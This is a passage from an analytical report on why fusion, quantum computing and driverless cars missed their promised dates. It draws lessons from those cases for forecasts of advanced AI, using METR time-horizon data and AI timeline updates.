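| ITER | Start in 2019, 500 megawatts of fusion power about ten years later | Research to start in 2034 and fusion with tritium in 2039 | 15 and 10 years expected |
| NIF | Ignition in about 2010 | Reached in December 2022 | 12 years |

Physics Today's *How long is the fuse on fusion* gives ITER's original dates, and the current ones come from a schedule adopted in 2024. ITER had a budget and an accepted design, but much of its recent delay came from repairing misshapen sections of its steel chamber and cracked cooling pipes. These are ordinary manufacturing faults on a very large, one-of-a-kind machine, and extra money does little to shorten the delay when each section has to fit against the next.

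Delays to private projects have been shorter so far, but the projects are also younger, and The Next Web reported in June that no start-up had reached breakeven. The industry's own timeline, published by the Fusion Industry Association (2024), put proof of concept in the mid-2020s and operating pilot plants in the early 2030s. CFS plans to open its first power station, in Virginia, in the early 2030s (Renigunta (2025), in *Global fusion energy investment surges to $2.64bn*). Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* reports that about 70% of the companies surveyed now expect the first commercial fusion electricity by the 2030s. A year earlier, 84% expected fusion power on the grid before the decade ended. The two surveys covered slightly different companies, so the drop may mean little.

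### Which obstacles money can remove

For the tokamak, reaching a Q of 10 now looks mostly input-limited. The physics has been tested on dozens of machines, and the main thing missing since the 1990s has been a machine with a large enough volume or a strong enough field. CFS says it can reach Q = 1 in two ways, at full field in an ordinary plasma or at a lower field in H-mode. The company has an incentive to sound confident, but its claim rests on the same data that outside physicists use. Some doubt remains because nobody has yet run a tokamak in which fusion supplies most of the heat, and such a plasma could behave in ways not seen in today's plasmas.

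TAE and General Fusion face a much larger gap. The best published triple product from TAE's machines is 2.3 × 10¹⁷, more than 3,000 times lower than TFTR's. General Fusion plans to heat a plasma by squeezing it, as a diesel engine heats air. In a 2018 test, the squeeze took 139 microseconds, but the electrons lost their heat in about 50. The density rose sharply, but the nuclei warmed only from 600 to 629 electronvolts, a small fraction of the 10,000 or more that a reactor needs. A bigger budget would pay for a larger machine that leaks less heat, but nobody knows whether the leakage would fall enough. These designs are still limited largely by ideas rather than money, although they could lead to a simpler power station if they worked.

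In the 2026 survey, 67% of fusion companies called funding their main short-term challenge, down from 84% a year earlier, and companies put the average cost of reaching a first commercial plant at $2.7 billion, according to Sustainability Online's *Global fusion industry saw record investment last year*. But Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* reported that the association's chief executive also said materials and the fuel cycle still need government help.

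Tritium fuel hardly exists in nature. A reactor producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. The reactor therefore has to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Engineers understand the reaction well, but no one has run a complete system that makes more tritium than it burns, extracts it and reuses it as fuel.

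The same neutrons damage the reactor's walls. The 1976 plan included a $500 million test reactor to expose materials to them, but no government built it. More money could pay to build one now and test many alloys side by side. It could not shorten the exposure much, because a sample that has to survive five years of neutrons needs years in the beam unless the source is far more intense than a power station. If CFS keeps to its schedule, it will have to choose the wall materials for its first plant before anyone has finished such a test.

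## Quantum computing investment and the record of its hardware milestones

Investors have put about as much money into quantum computing as into private fusion companies, and more than half of the quantum money arrived in 2025. Companies already sell small quantum computers. But no quantum computer has yet beaten ordinary computers at a task of practical value, according to DeepTech's *MIT最新量子报告* (2026), a summary of a report by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the consulting firm Accenture.

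An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Several qubits can also be entangled, meaning their states depend on one another. These properties help with only a few kinds of problems, but the gain on those can be very large.

The best-known example is factoring. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum method for finding the prime factors of a large number, which would break the widely used encryption system RSA. The idea can be worked through by hand for the number 15. Dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, which repeat every four steps. Raising 2 to half that number of steps gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

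RSA commonly uses numbers of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, and no ordinary computer could find the repeating pattern in the powers in a reasonable time. A quantum computer would calculate all the powers in superposition, then combine them so that measuring the qubits reveals the length of the pattern.

### Physical and logical qubits

Heat, stray fields and imperfect control all disturb qubits. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reports that the best large machines had only recently achieved 99.9% accuracy for operations on two qubits, or three nines in Karpathy's terms. It compares this with the error rates that many applications need, which are below one in ten billion, or ten nines.

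Engineers hope to get the other seven from error correction. They spread the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many unreliable "physical" ones. In the most widely used scheme, the surface code, a logical qubit is a square grid of data qubits with "measure" qubits between them. The measure qubits repeatedly check whether their neighbors still agree, without reading the stored information. An ordinary computer, called the decoder, then works out which errors probably happened.

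The size of the grid is the code distance, d. A logical qubit needs d² data qubits and d² − 1 measure qubits, or 2d² − 1 in all. If p is the physical error rate and p_thr is a threshold that depends on the code, the logical error rate is roughly:

ε(d) ∝ (p / p_thr)^((d + 1)/2)

Each time d rises by two, the logical error rate therefore falls by a factor Λ (lambda):

Λ = ε(d) / ε(d + 2) ≈ p_thr / p

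If the physical error rate is above the threshold, Λ is less than 1 and a larger grid makes the logical qubit worse, because the extra qubits add more errors than the code removes. Buying more qubits therefore helps a company only when the error rate is below the threshold, which is why the whole field's rate of progress depends on error correction.

Nobody had definitively shown a chip below the threshold until Google did so in 2024 with a chip called Willow. At d = 7, its logical qubit used 101 physical qubits (97 from the formula and four extra to remove a particular kind of error). It had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle of error correction, and Λ was 2.14. If the same trend continues, the error rate at a larger distance is:

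ε(d) = 0.00143 / 2.14^((d − 7)/2)

For an error rate of one in a million, the divisor has to be 1,430:

(d − 7)/2 = ln(1,430) / ln(2.14) ≈ 9.55

Each step raises the distance by two, so the engineers need ten steps to reach d = 27. At that distance, one logical qubit takes 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits, the figure Google's researchers also reached.

The table shows the same calculation for better physical qubits. Halving the physical error rate doubles Λ and lowers the starting error at d = 7 by a factor of 2⁴ = 16.

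| Physical error rate | Λ | Physical qubits for an error of one in a million | Physical qubits for one in ten billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on Willow | 2.14 | 1,457 (d = 27) | 5,201 (d = 51) |
| Half | 4.28 | 449 (d = 15) | 1,457 (d = 27) |
| A quarter | 8.56 | 161 (d = 9) | 721 (d = 19) |

The lower rows are somewhat optimistic, because Willow's logical errors responded less strongly to physical errors than the formula predicts. Even so, the table shows why a company might prefer a small improvement in its qubits to a much larger chip. Money can pay for the extra qubits in the first row fairly directly, but reaching the second row requires engineers to find out what is causing the remaining errors.

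The trend may also stop before the error rate reaches one in ten billion. Google's researchers used a simpler code, which corrects only one kind of error at a time, to look for rare failures. On earlier chips, bursts of errors about every ten seconds had kept the error rate from falling below roughly one in a million. A change in the circuit design seems to have fixed this, but a new limit appeared at one in ten billion. In 5.5 hours, six bursts each hit about 30 neighboring qubits, and the researchers did not know why. Like developers of driverless cars, they found the rarer failure only after fixing the more common one and running the machine long enough.

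That chip had 72 qubits. If the rate of bursts grows in proportion to the number of qubits, a million-qubit machine would have about four per second, though a large error-correcting code might survive some of them.

Results have continued to improve since then. In October 2026, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* reported success with another type of code.

### Where the money came from

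Zabelin and Allaway (2026), in *Bit by Qubit*, an analysis for the financial data company PitchBook, give venture capital investment in quantum computing by year, here in billions of dollars:

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 3.93 |

Investment barely changed from 2021 to 2024, then tripled in 2025. Nearly half of the 2025 total went to two companies, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum. Another $1.17 billion followed in the first quarter of 2026. Zabelin and Allaway attribute the increase partly to progress in error correction, competition between governments and the arrival of large institutional investors. The timing is consistent with a role for error correction, since Google published its result in August 2024, but they also say that quantum companies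 benefited from the excitement about AI.

DeepTech puts investment in all quantum technology, including sensors and secure communication, at $10.9 billion in 2025, up from $2.75 billion in 2024. Listed companies raised $5.67 billion of the 2025 total, more than half. Quantum computing alone received $8.43 billion in 2025, out of $15.08 billion since 2014. McKinsey's *Quantum investment surge* gives a higher figure for private money in 2025, about $12.3 billion. In June 2026 Quantinuum raised another $1.7 billion by listing its shares.

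Government figures are larger but less informative. Zabelin and Allaway count $10.2 billion of new public commitments in 2025, up from $4.9 billion in 2024 and $1.2 billion in 2019. Japan's $7.4 billion program, which will be spent over several years, makes up most of the 2025 figure. PostQuantum (2026) reports that an industry group, the Quantum Economic Development Consortium (QED-C), separately counted $12.7 billion in 2025 and $56.7 billion in total. Announcements can also far exceed spending. News outlets reported in 2017 that a Chinese national laboratory would cost up to $10 billion, but confirmed spending on its first phase is closer to $1 billion.

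None of these totals shows how much IBM, Google and Microsoft spend on quantum computers from their own budgets. The cost of driverless cars was hard to determine for the same reason.

Customers pay for today's machines. QED-C's *Global Quantum Computing Market to Double by 2028* (2026) puts the quantum computing market at $1.4 billion in 2025. That estimate is uncertain, since Zabelin and Allaway put China's sector alone at about $1.6 billion. If the machines cannot yet do anything useful better than ordinary computers, most buyers must be paying to experiment or prepare, and they could stop if useful machines take too long to arrive.

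### Qubit counts and later targets

For years, companies reported their progress mainly by the number of qubits. IBM released Condor, a 1,121-qubit chip, in 2023. Its next chips, Heron and Nighthawk, had only 133 and 120 qubits. DeepTech explains that IBM had shifted its attention from the number of qubits to the quality of the circuits.

IBM had a good technical reason to change the measure, since adding poor qubits does not let a machine run a longer calculation. But changing measures also makes a company's progress harder to judge. Someone who looked only at qubit count would wrongly conclude that IBM had gone backward by almost 90%. Accepting every new measure, however, would mean never finding a missed target. The industry still has no agreed standard for comparing machines.

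The newer targets count logical qubits:

| Target or forecast | Due |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of logical qubits, on leading companies' roadmaps | 2030 |
| 100 error-corrected qubits on each type of machine, set by the European Union | 2030 |
| At least one industrially useful quantum computer, which DARPA considers more likely than not | 2033 |
| Thousands of error-corrected qubits on each type of machine, set by the European Union | 2035 |

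All of these dates are still ahead, so no target has been missed yet. The targets also leave room for another change in what is measured, because logical qubits can have different error rates. A hundred logical qubits like the one on Willow would need about 10,000 physical qubits. A hundred with an error rate of one in a million would need about 146,000, unless the physical qubits or the codes improve. It is therefore hard to judge whether a 2030 target has been met unless the target specifies an error rate.

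### DARPA's assessment

DARPA, the agency that ran the desert races for robot cars, started its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in mid-2024 to find out whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs to run. In Stage A, a company describes its design and can receive up to $1 million. In Stage B, it produces a research plan and a list of risks and can receive up to $15 million. In Stage C, government experts check whether the machine can be built and will work as designed, and the company can receive up to $300 million. IBM (2026) says the experts test hardware as well as plans.

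| Company | Type of qubit | Recent step | Stage in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Superconducting circuits | Moved from Condor to smaller, better chips | C |
| Google | Superconducting circuits | Got below the error threshold in 2024 | A |
| IonQ | Trapped ions | Entered the final stage in October 2026 | C |
| Rigetti | Superconducting circuits | Entered Stage A | Not on the active list |
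| PsiQuantum | Light | Raised $1 billion in September 2025 | C |
| Quantinuum | Trapped ions | Agreed in August 2026 to put its Helios machine in an Oracle data center | B |
| Microsoft | Topological, a design meant to resist errors by itself | Built a chip called Majorana 1 | C |

DARPA's stages do not rank the companies. Google has the best-known result in error correction but joined only in September 2025. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had a head start because they were already in a smaller pilot program, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection*. TipRanks listed Rigetti among the first entrants. Rigetti's absence from the active list does not prove that it failed, because DARPA leaves out companies that are between contracts. IBM, IonQ, Atom Computing and Diraq joined Stage C in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*.

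DARPA expects at least one company to succeed because the companies face different obstacles. If the six companies in Stage C had independent chances of success, just an 11% chance each would make at least one success more likely than not (1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50). This is Scherer's argument for trying several solutions at once, and it applies better here than it did to driverless cars because a flaw in superconducting circuits need not affect machines that use trapped ions or light.

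The companies' chances are not fully independent, though, because they all need error correction to work on a large scale and customers with problems valuable enough to pay for the machine. If useful problems turn out to be scarce, all six companies could build what they promised and still fail DARPA's test.

### How ideas made the machine smaller

Progress in quantum computing also comes from reducing the hardware a computation needs. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, lowered the estimate to under one million. Both papers assume the same hardware, with one error per thousand operations and one error-correction cycle per microsecond, so better qubits explain none of the reduction.

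Much of it came from arithmetic. Researchers had widely assumed that calculating with a 2,048-bit number would take at least 2,048 logical qubits, because the machine had to hold the whole number. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a method that needs fewer. It works with remainders after division by many small primes, each of which needs only a few qubits, and then calculates only some of the digits of the result. Shor's method still works with this approximation because it needs only the length of the repeating pattern.

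At first the tradeoff was poor, because using about one-sixth as many logical qubits required roughly a thousand times as many of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney cut the number of these operations by more than a factor of 100. He also stored idle logical qubits more densely and used fewer resources to prepare the special states that the operations consume.

The new machine would be smaller but slower, taking up to a week instead of the eight hours estimated in 2019. At the upper limits of the estimate, it would use about 7 million qubit-days, compared with 6.7 million for the 2019 machine. This is still an excellent trade, because nobody can build 20 million qubits, and someone who wants to read a secret message can usually wait a week.

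The estimates fell again in 2026, mostly by assuming different hardware:

- In February, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) reduced the number to about 100,000 with codes that store many logical qubits in one block. These codes need connections between distant qubits, which the surface code does not.
- In May, *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) described a machine made of single atoms. It also expected that the denser codes could bring the number below 100,000, although decoding them is slow.
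- In October, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, gave 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days.

Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error, so the code has to correct only the other. The October estimate requires each qubit to go about 100 years without an error of the suppressed kind, far longer than anyone has measured. If each qubit went only an hour without one, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Most of the researchers work for Alice & Bob, a company that makes cat qubits, so they have an interest in a low estimate.

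Gidney's figure has weak points too. Ivezic notes in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (2026) that it assumes a chip with no defective qubits. It also assumes that the control system reacts within 10 microseconds, while Google's real-time decoder took an average of 63 microseconds in 2024.

In 2010, breaking RSA was estimated to take about a billion qubits, and by 2025 the estimate had halved roughly every year and a half. Venture investors were putting only about $1 billion a year into the field when Gidney and others made the latest reduction, and the work took a few people and some ordinary computers. It still owed something to the investment boom, since Gidney works for Google's quantum team. But nobody could have ordered the 2024 arithmetic in advance, and a thousand extra engineers might not have found it. New ideas can also threaten newer encryption. Eddy (2026),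 in *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny*, reported that Anthropic's Claude had found a theoretical quantum attack on two of the encryption standards meant to replace RSA.

### Brooks's doubts about digital machines

Brooks, whose driverless car forecasts were right about some dates and far too late on others, expects little from quantum computers of this kind before 2036. He thinks the successful ones will be closer to analog computers. Such a machine arranges its qubits to behave like the material or molecule a scientist wants to study, instead of running a program step by step. He doubts that a new error correction method can emerge, pass its tests and reach large-scale production within ten years.

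He also points to the record for factoring. In 2001 a group at IBM used a quantum computer to factor 15, a four-bit number. By late 2024 the largest number that anyone had factored on a real digital quantum computer had 35 bits. Brooks estimates that at this pace it could take another 500 years to reach the smallest RSA keys in use, which have 1,024 bits. (His figures actually give about 730.)

But the factoring record is a poor guide to the future. According to Pappalardo and colleagues, a machine without error correction can perform thousands of operations before errors ruin the result, while breaking RSA takes billions. Until logical qubits are good enough, the record will barely rise, however much the hardware improves. After that, it could rise by hundreds of bits within a few generations of machines.

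Google's result also answers part of Brooks's doubt about error correction. Physicists had described the surface code by 2002, and the Willow chip showed that it works, so engineers do not need a new method. But his doubt about large-scale production remains, because Google stored a single logical qubit and did not calculate with it. The qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. Gidney's machine would have to keep more than a thousand logical qubits working together for days.

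Brooks could be right about which machines earn money first even if DARPA is right about 2033, because an analog machine with no logical qubits may still be useful to chemists.

Pappalardo and colleagues propose a test that could show much earlier whether digital machines are on course. The test is a 512-bit problem related to factoring that ordinary computers can already solve, so anyone can check the answer. It uses every part of the calculation needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key, but needs 208 logical qubits instead of 1,433. With their design, it would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Each qubit would still have to go about two months without the kind of error that cat qubits suppress, which is also far beyond anything measured so far.

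## What the episode implies for forecasts of advanced AI

Rodney Brooks, who doubts digital quantum computers, also used driverless cars to argue in 2019 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a long way off. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person can. Other writers have since drawn their own lessons for AI from driverless cars. They disagree partly because "driverless cars were late" can mean three different things:

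- The capability was late. Google promised it for 2017, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020.
- Deployment was late. Waymo needed more than five further years to reach ten metropolitan areas, and it still provides only about 1% of American ride-hailing trips.
- Profit is late. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo still loses about $2 billion a quarter.

Delays in capability and in commercial returns need not go together. Waymo has been able to run cars without a human driver for six years but has not made a profit, while Tesla charged for software that could not yet drive without a human.

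### Brooks's lower bound

Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, reasoned that a machine with general human abilities must be able to drive, because people can. AGI therefore cannot arrive before a car that drives as well as a person does. Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's project, had spoken of 30 to 50 years for driverless cars. Brooks thought AGI was much harder than driving, so he considered even the average guess of 18 experts in a recent book, the year 2099, wildly optimistic. (He was one of the 18, and had said 2200.)

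The logic is sound, but the estimate of 30 to 50 years is doubtful. A reader pointed Brooks to an interview in which Urmson expected small-scale services within five years, followed by a gradual phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that Urmson meant Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere. In that interview, though, Urmson seems to have meant the time deployment would take, and the first small service opened the next year.

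It is also circular to argue that AGI is far off because driverless cars are. If AGI arrived in 2030, it could drive or write software that could, so driverless cars would arrive at about the same time. Anyone who says they will take until 2050 has already assumed that AGI won't come first.

Brooks's argument also applies only to AI that can do everything. An AI that could run a laboratory but not drive a car would fail his definition of AGI but might still transform the economy. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who bet on ten robotaxi cities, thinks it quite possible that AI will be able to run a laboratory before it can drive. Evolution made people excellent at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving could be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, or harder.

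### Lee's comparison with 2018

In January 2025 Lee wrote that the mood in the AI industry felt a lot like the mood in self-driving in 2018, the year of Waymo's minivan announcement. The two periods are alike in that rich companies had made a real technical advance and placed enormous orders before anyone knew how soon the product would be reliable.

Almost two years later, the commercial comparison has held up badly. In 2020 robotaxi companies still had almost no revenue, and Uber was giving away its self-driving unit. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

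Taken literally, the comparison is also less gloomy than it sounds. Waymo opened its driverless service less than three years after the start of 2018 and reached ten metropolitan areas after about eight. The same schedule from January 2025 would bring the first dependable unsupervised AI in late 2027 and wide use around 2033. (Most of the leading companies would also have to give up along the way.)

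### Slow spread after the capability arrives

In an essay that treats driving as a case study for general AI, Andrej Karpathy argued that change comes gradually even after the capability exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and companies find faster ways to run them.

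Waymo's slow expansion since 2020 fits this view. Kapoor and colleagues also mention resistance to self-driving cars, despite the cars' better safety record, as an example of people defending the status quo. That resistance explains only part of the delay, because some apparent institutional caution, such as California's freeway ban, was a response to errors that engineers had not yet fixed.

AI can also reach its users much faster than robotaxis can. Waymo has to buy another car for every few dozen rides a day, whereas an AI company can give a new model to all its customers at once. The customers then have to reorganize their work around it, which may be the slow part. Driverless cars offer little evidence on how long that takes, because passengers don't have to change how they work to ride in one.

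### Why driving may be a special case

Christiano lost his bets, but in 2023 he warned against drawing a strong conclusion from them. Driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and the driver's main job is to avoid a mistake in the rare dangerous ones. A programmer can stop to think, write tests and correct the code before anyone uses it. Christiano therefore saw no good reason to expect the need for reliability to hold back AI in software engineering as much as it held back self-driving cars.

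Testing makes the difference larger for machines than for people, because a developer can let an AI write millions of programs and train it on the ones that pass their tests. A self-driving car developer can use this kind of trial and error only in simulation.

Cars also limit the size of the AI. A driving network has to produce its output within a fraction of a second on a computer that the car carries and powers. A computer that draws 36 watts would use 0.36 kilowatt-hours in ten hours of driving, less than 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A computer a hundred times as powerful, with no gain in efficiency, would use 65%. Language models run in data centers, so their developers could make them vastly larger. The limit on size probably explains more of Tesla's delay than Waymo's, because a robotaxi can carry more expensive equipment than a family car.

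Experts in the two fields also disagreed with Christiano's forecasts in opposite directions. The people he knew in self-driving thought a 30% chance of driverless cars in ten cities by July 2023 was too high, and they were right to doubt that date. He gave the same 30% to "transformative" AI by July 2033, meaning systems as economically important as cheap simulations of any human expert. The AI researchers he most respected thought this was too low. If the lesson of driverless cars is to trust the people closest to a technology, that lesson favors earlier dates for AI. But Christiano selected these researchers himself, and people who expect AI to matter soon are more likely to work on it.

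He did accept one lesson in favor of caution, that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much wider than he would have guessed from academic tests. He expected the same gap throughout machine learning. Overall, he said, the episode had made his AI forecasts only slightly more cautious.

### How far one late technology should move a forecast

A small calculation shows why a single case should have a limited effect. Let q be the chance that an ambitious technology arrives about when its developers promise. Suppose that a forecaster begins with no idea of q and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After she has seen some cases, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the chance that the next technology will be on time:

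chance = (1 + cases on time) / (2 + all cases)

With no past cases to go on, a forecaster's estimate of the chance that a heavily funded technology arrives on time is 1/2. One late case, driverless cars, lowers it to 1/3. The effect is smaller if she already has other cases in mind. The table counts fusion and one of the five crash programs, the War on Cancer, as late, and the other four programs as on time.

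| Other technologies she counts as similar to AI | Before adding driverless cars | After adding them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% |
| Fusion | 33% | 25% |
| The five crash programs | 71% | 63% |
| Fusion and the five crash programs | 63% | 56% |

Including driverless cars lowers the forecast by 7 to 17 percentage points. The choice of the other technologies matters more, since the final forecast ranges from 25% to 63% depending on which are included. The companies that missed their dates for driverless cars count as one case because they faced the same obstacles. A forecaster who thinks driving only half resembles AI can count it as half a case, which lowers a 50% forecast to 40% instead of 33%.

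No list is clearly the right one. The crash programs are famous largely because they succeeded, so the last two rows are probably too optimistic. Measurements of AI itself are better evidence than any of these lists.

### METR's comparison across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put driving and other AI skills on one scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. For most skills, METR took published test scores, estimated how long each task takes a person, and fitted a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. With the slope METR typically found, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

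For driving, METR used the distance between disengagements that Tesla owners had recorded. It converted miles into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements come at a constant rate, a car that averages an hour between them has a 50% chance of going ln 2 ≈ 0.69 hours, or 42 minutes, without one.

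In early 2025 the horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, and they were doubling every two to six months. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes between 7 and 20 months. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every 20 months, so a tenfold improvement would take five and a half years. Horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, but were growing about as fast. METR found no skill in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

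These results count against the idea that slow progress in driving reveals a general limit of AI, because progress in software should then have been slow too. But driving was the only skill that METR measured in everyday use. It measured the others with benchmarks, which it expects to be easier than real work, so part of the difference in progress may come from how the skills were measured.

The driving data also cover only one company's supervised product. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but could not include it, because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary figures. Even for Tesla, the trend would have been a poor guide. In January 2025, owners reported 40 miles of city driving between critical interventions. At METR's growth rate, that figure would take about 23 years to reach 625,000 miles, which is roughly how far human drivers go between airbag crashes in Waymo's benchmark.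 Tesla removed the monitors from some of its cars after one year. Many interventions would not have ended in a crash, and Tesla could choose where the unmonitored cars drove.

### Newer measurements

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons, the length of tasks AI can finish, were doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 24 times the 100-minute horizon typical for software tasks 20 months earlier, in early 2025. At the rate METR found for Tesla, the horizon would only have doubled in that time.

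The comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The same proportional increase in horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

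A week-long horizon also means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short. Most METR tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check, and cautioned that progress in other areas might not have sped up as much.

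METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

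Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between tests and real work. He compared horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Each gap is a little over five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would be about a year and a half behind the tests. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October, which would mean the delay is getting longer. Christiano noticed the same gap in driving, though a delay of a year and a half would still be short compared with the one robotaxis had.

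### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its early numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that figure to about 75%. Google promised driverless cars in five years and took eight, which by the same measure is 63% of the promised pace. If AI progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's final phase would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

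The group's forecasts have since moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the world's best AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows its development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Unlike Musk, who kept predicting that driverless cars were about a year away, the group has moved its dates in both directions and published its errors.

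The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

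Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help the researchers must be getting:

1. AI improves through better software and more computing power. If better software alone doubles the overall pace, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Software progress needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
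3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff estimate their own speedup at about twelve times. Cotra's second step is mathematically equivalent to setting λ to 0.5 in the knowledge production function.

Driverless cars never had this kind of feedback. A better robotaxi could collect more data, but it could not do its engineers' work. Delays in developing self-driving cars are therefore a poor guide to how fast a technology will progress when it speeds up its own development, if the speedup continues.

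But the evidence for the speedup has gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR said that much of this had several plausible interpretations. The staff's estimate is also the kind of figure that programmers misjudged in METR's 2025 experiment. Some of the group's simpler methods, which give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, extend a recent burst of progress in a straight line, as people did after the desert races.

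The forecast for 2027 depends heavily on whether AI learns to choose good research questions, because nobody can check such a choice quickly. The judgment tasks in METR's update suggest that AI is still weak at making these choices. But an AI could be very useful to a laboratory even if only three of every ten experiments it proposed worked. AI could therefore take over much of AI research well before a hospital would let it treat patients without a doctor.
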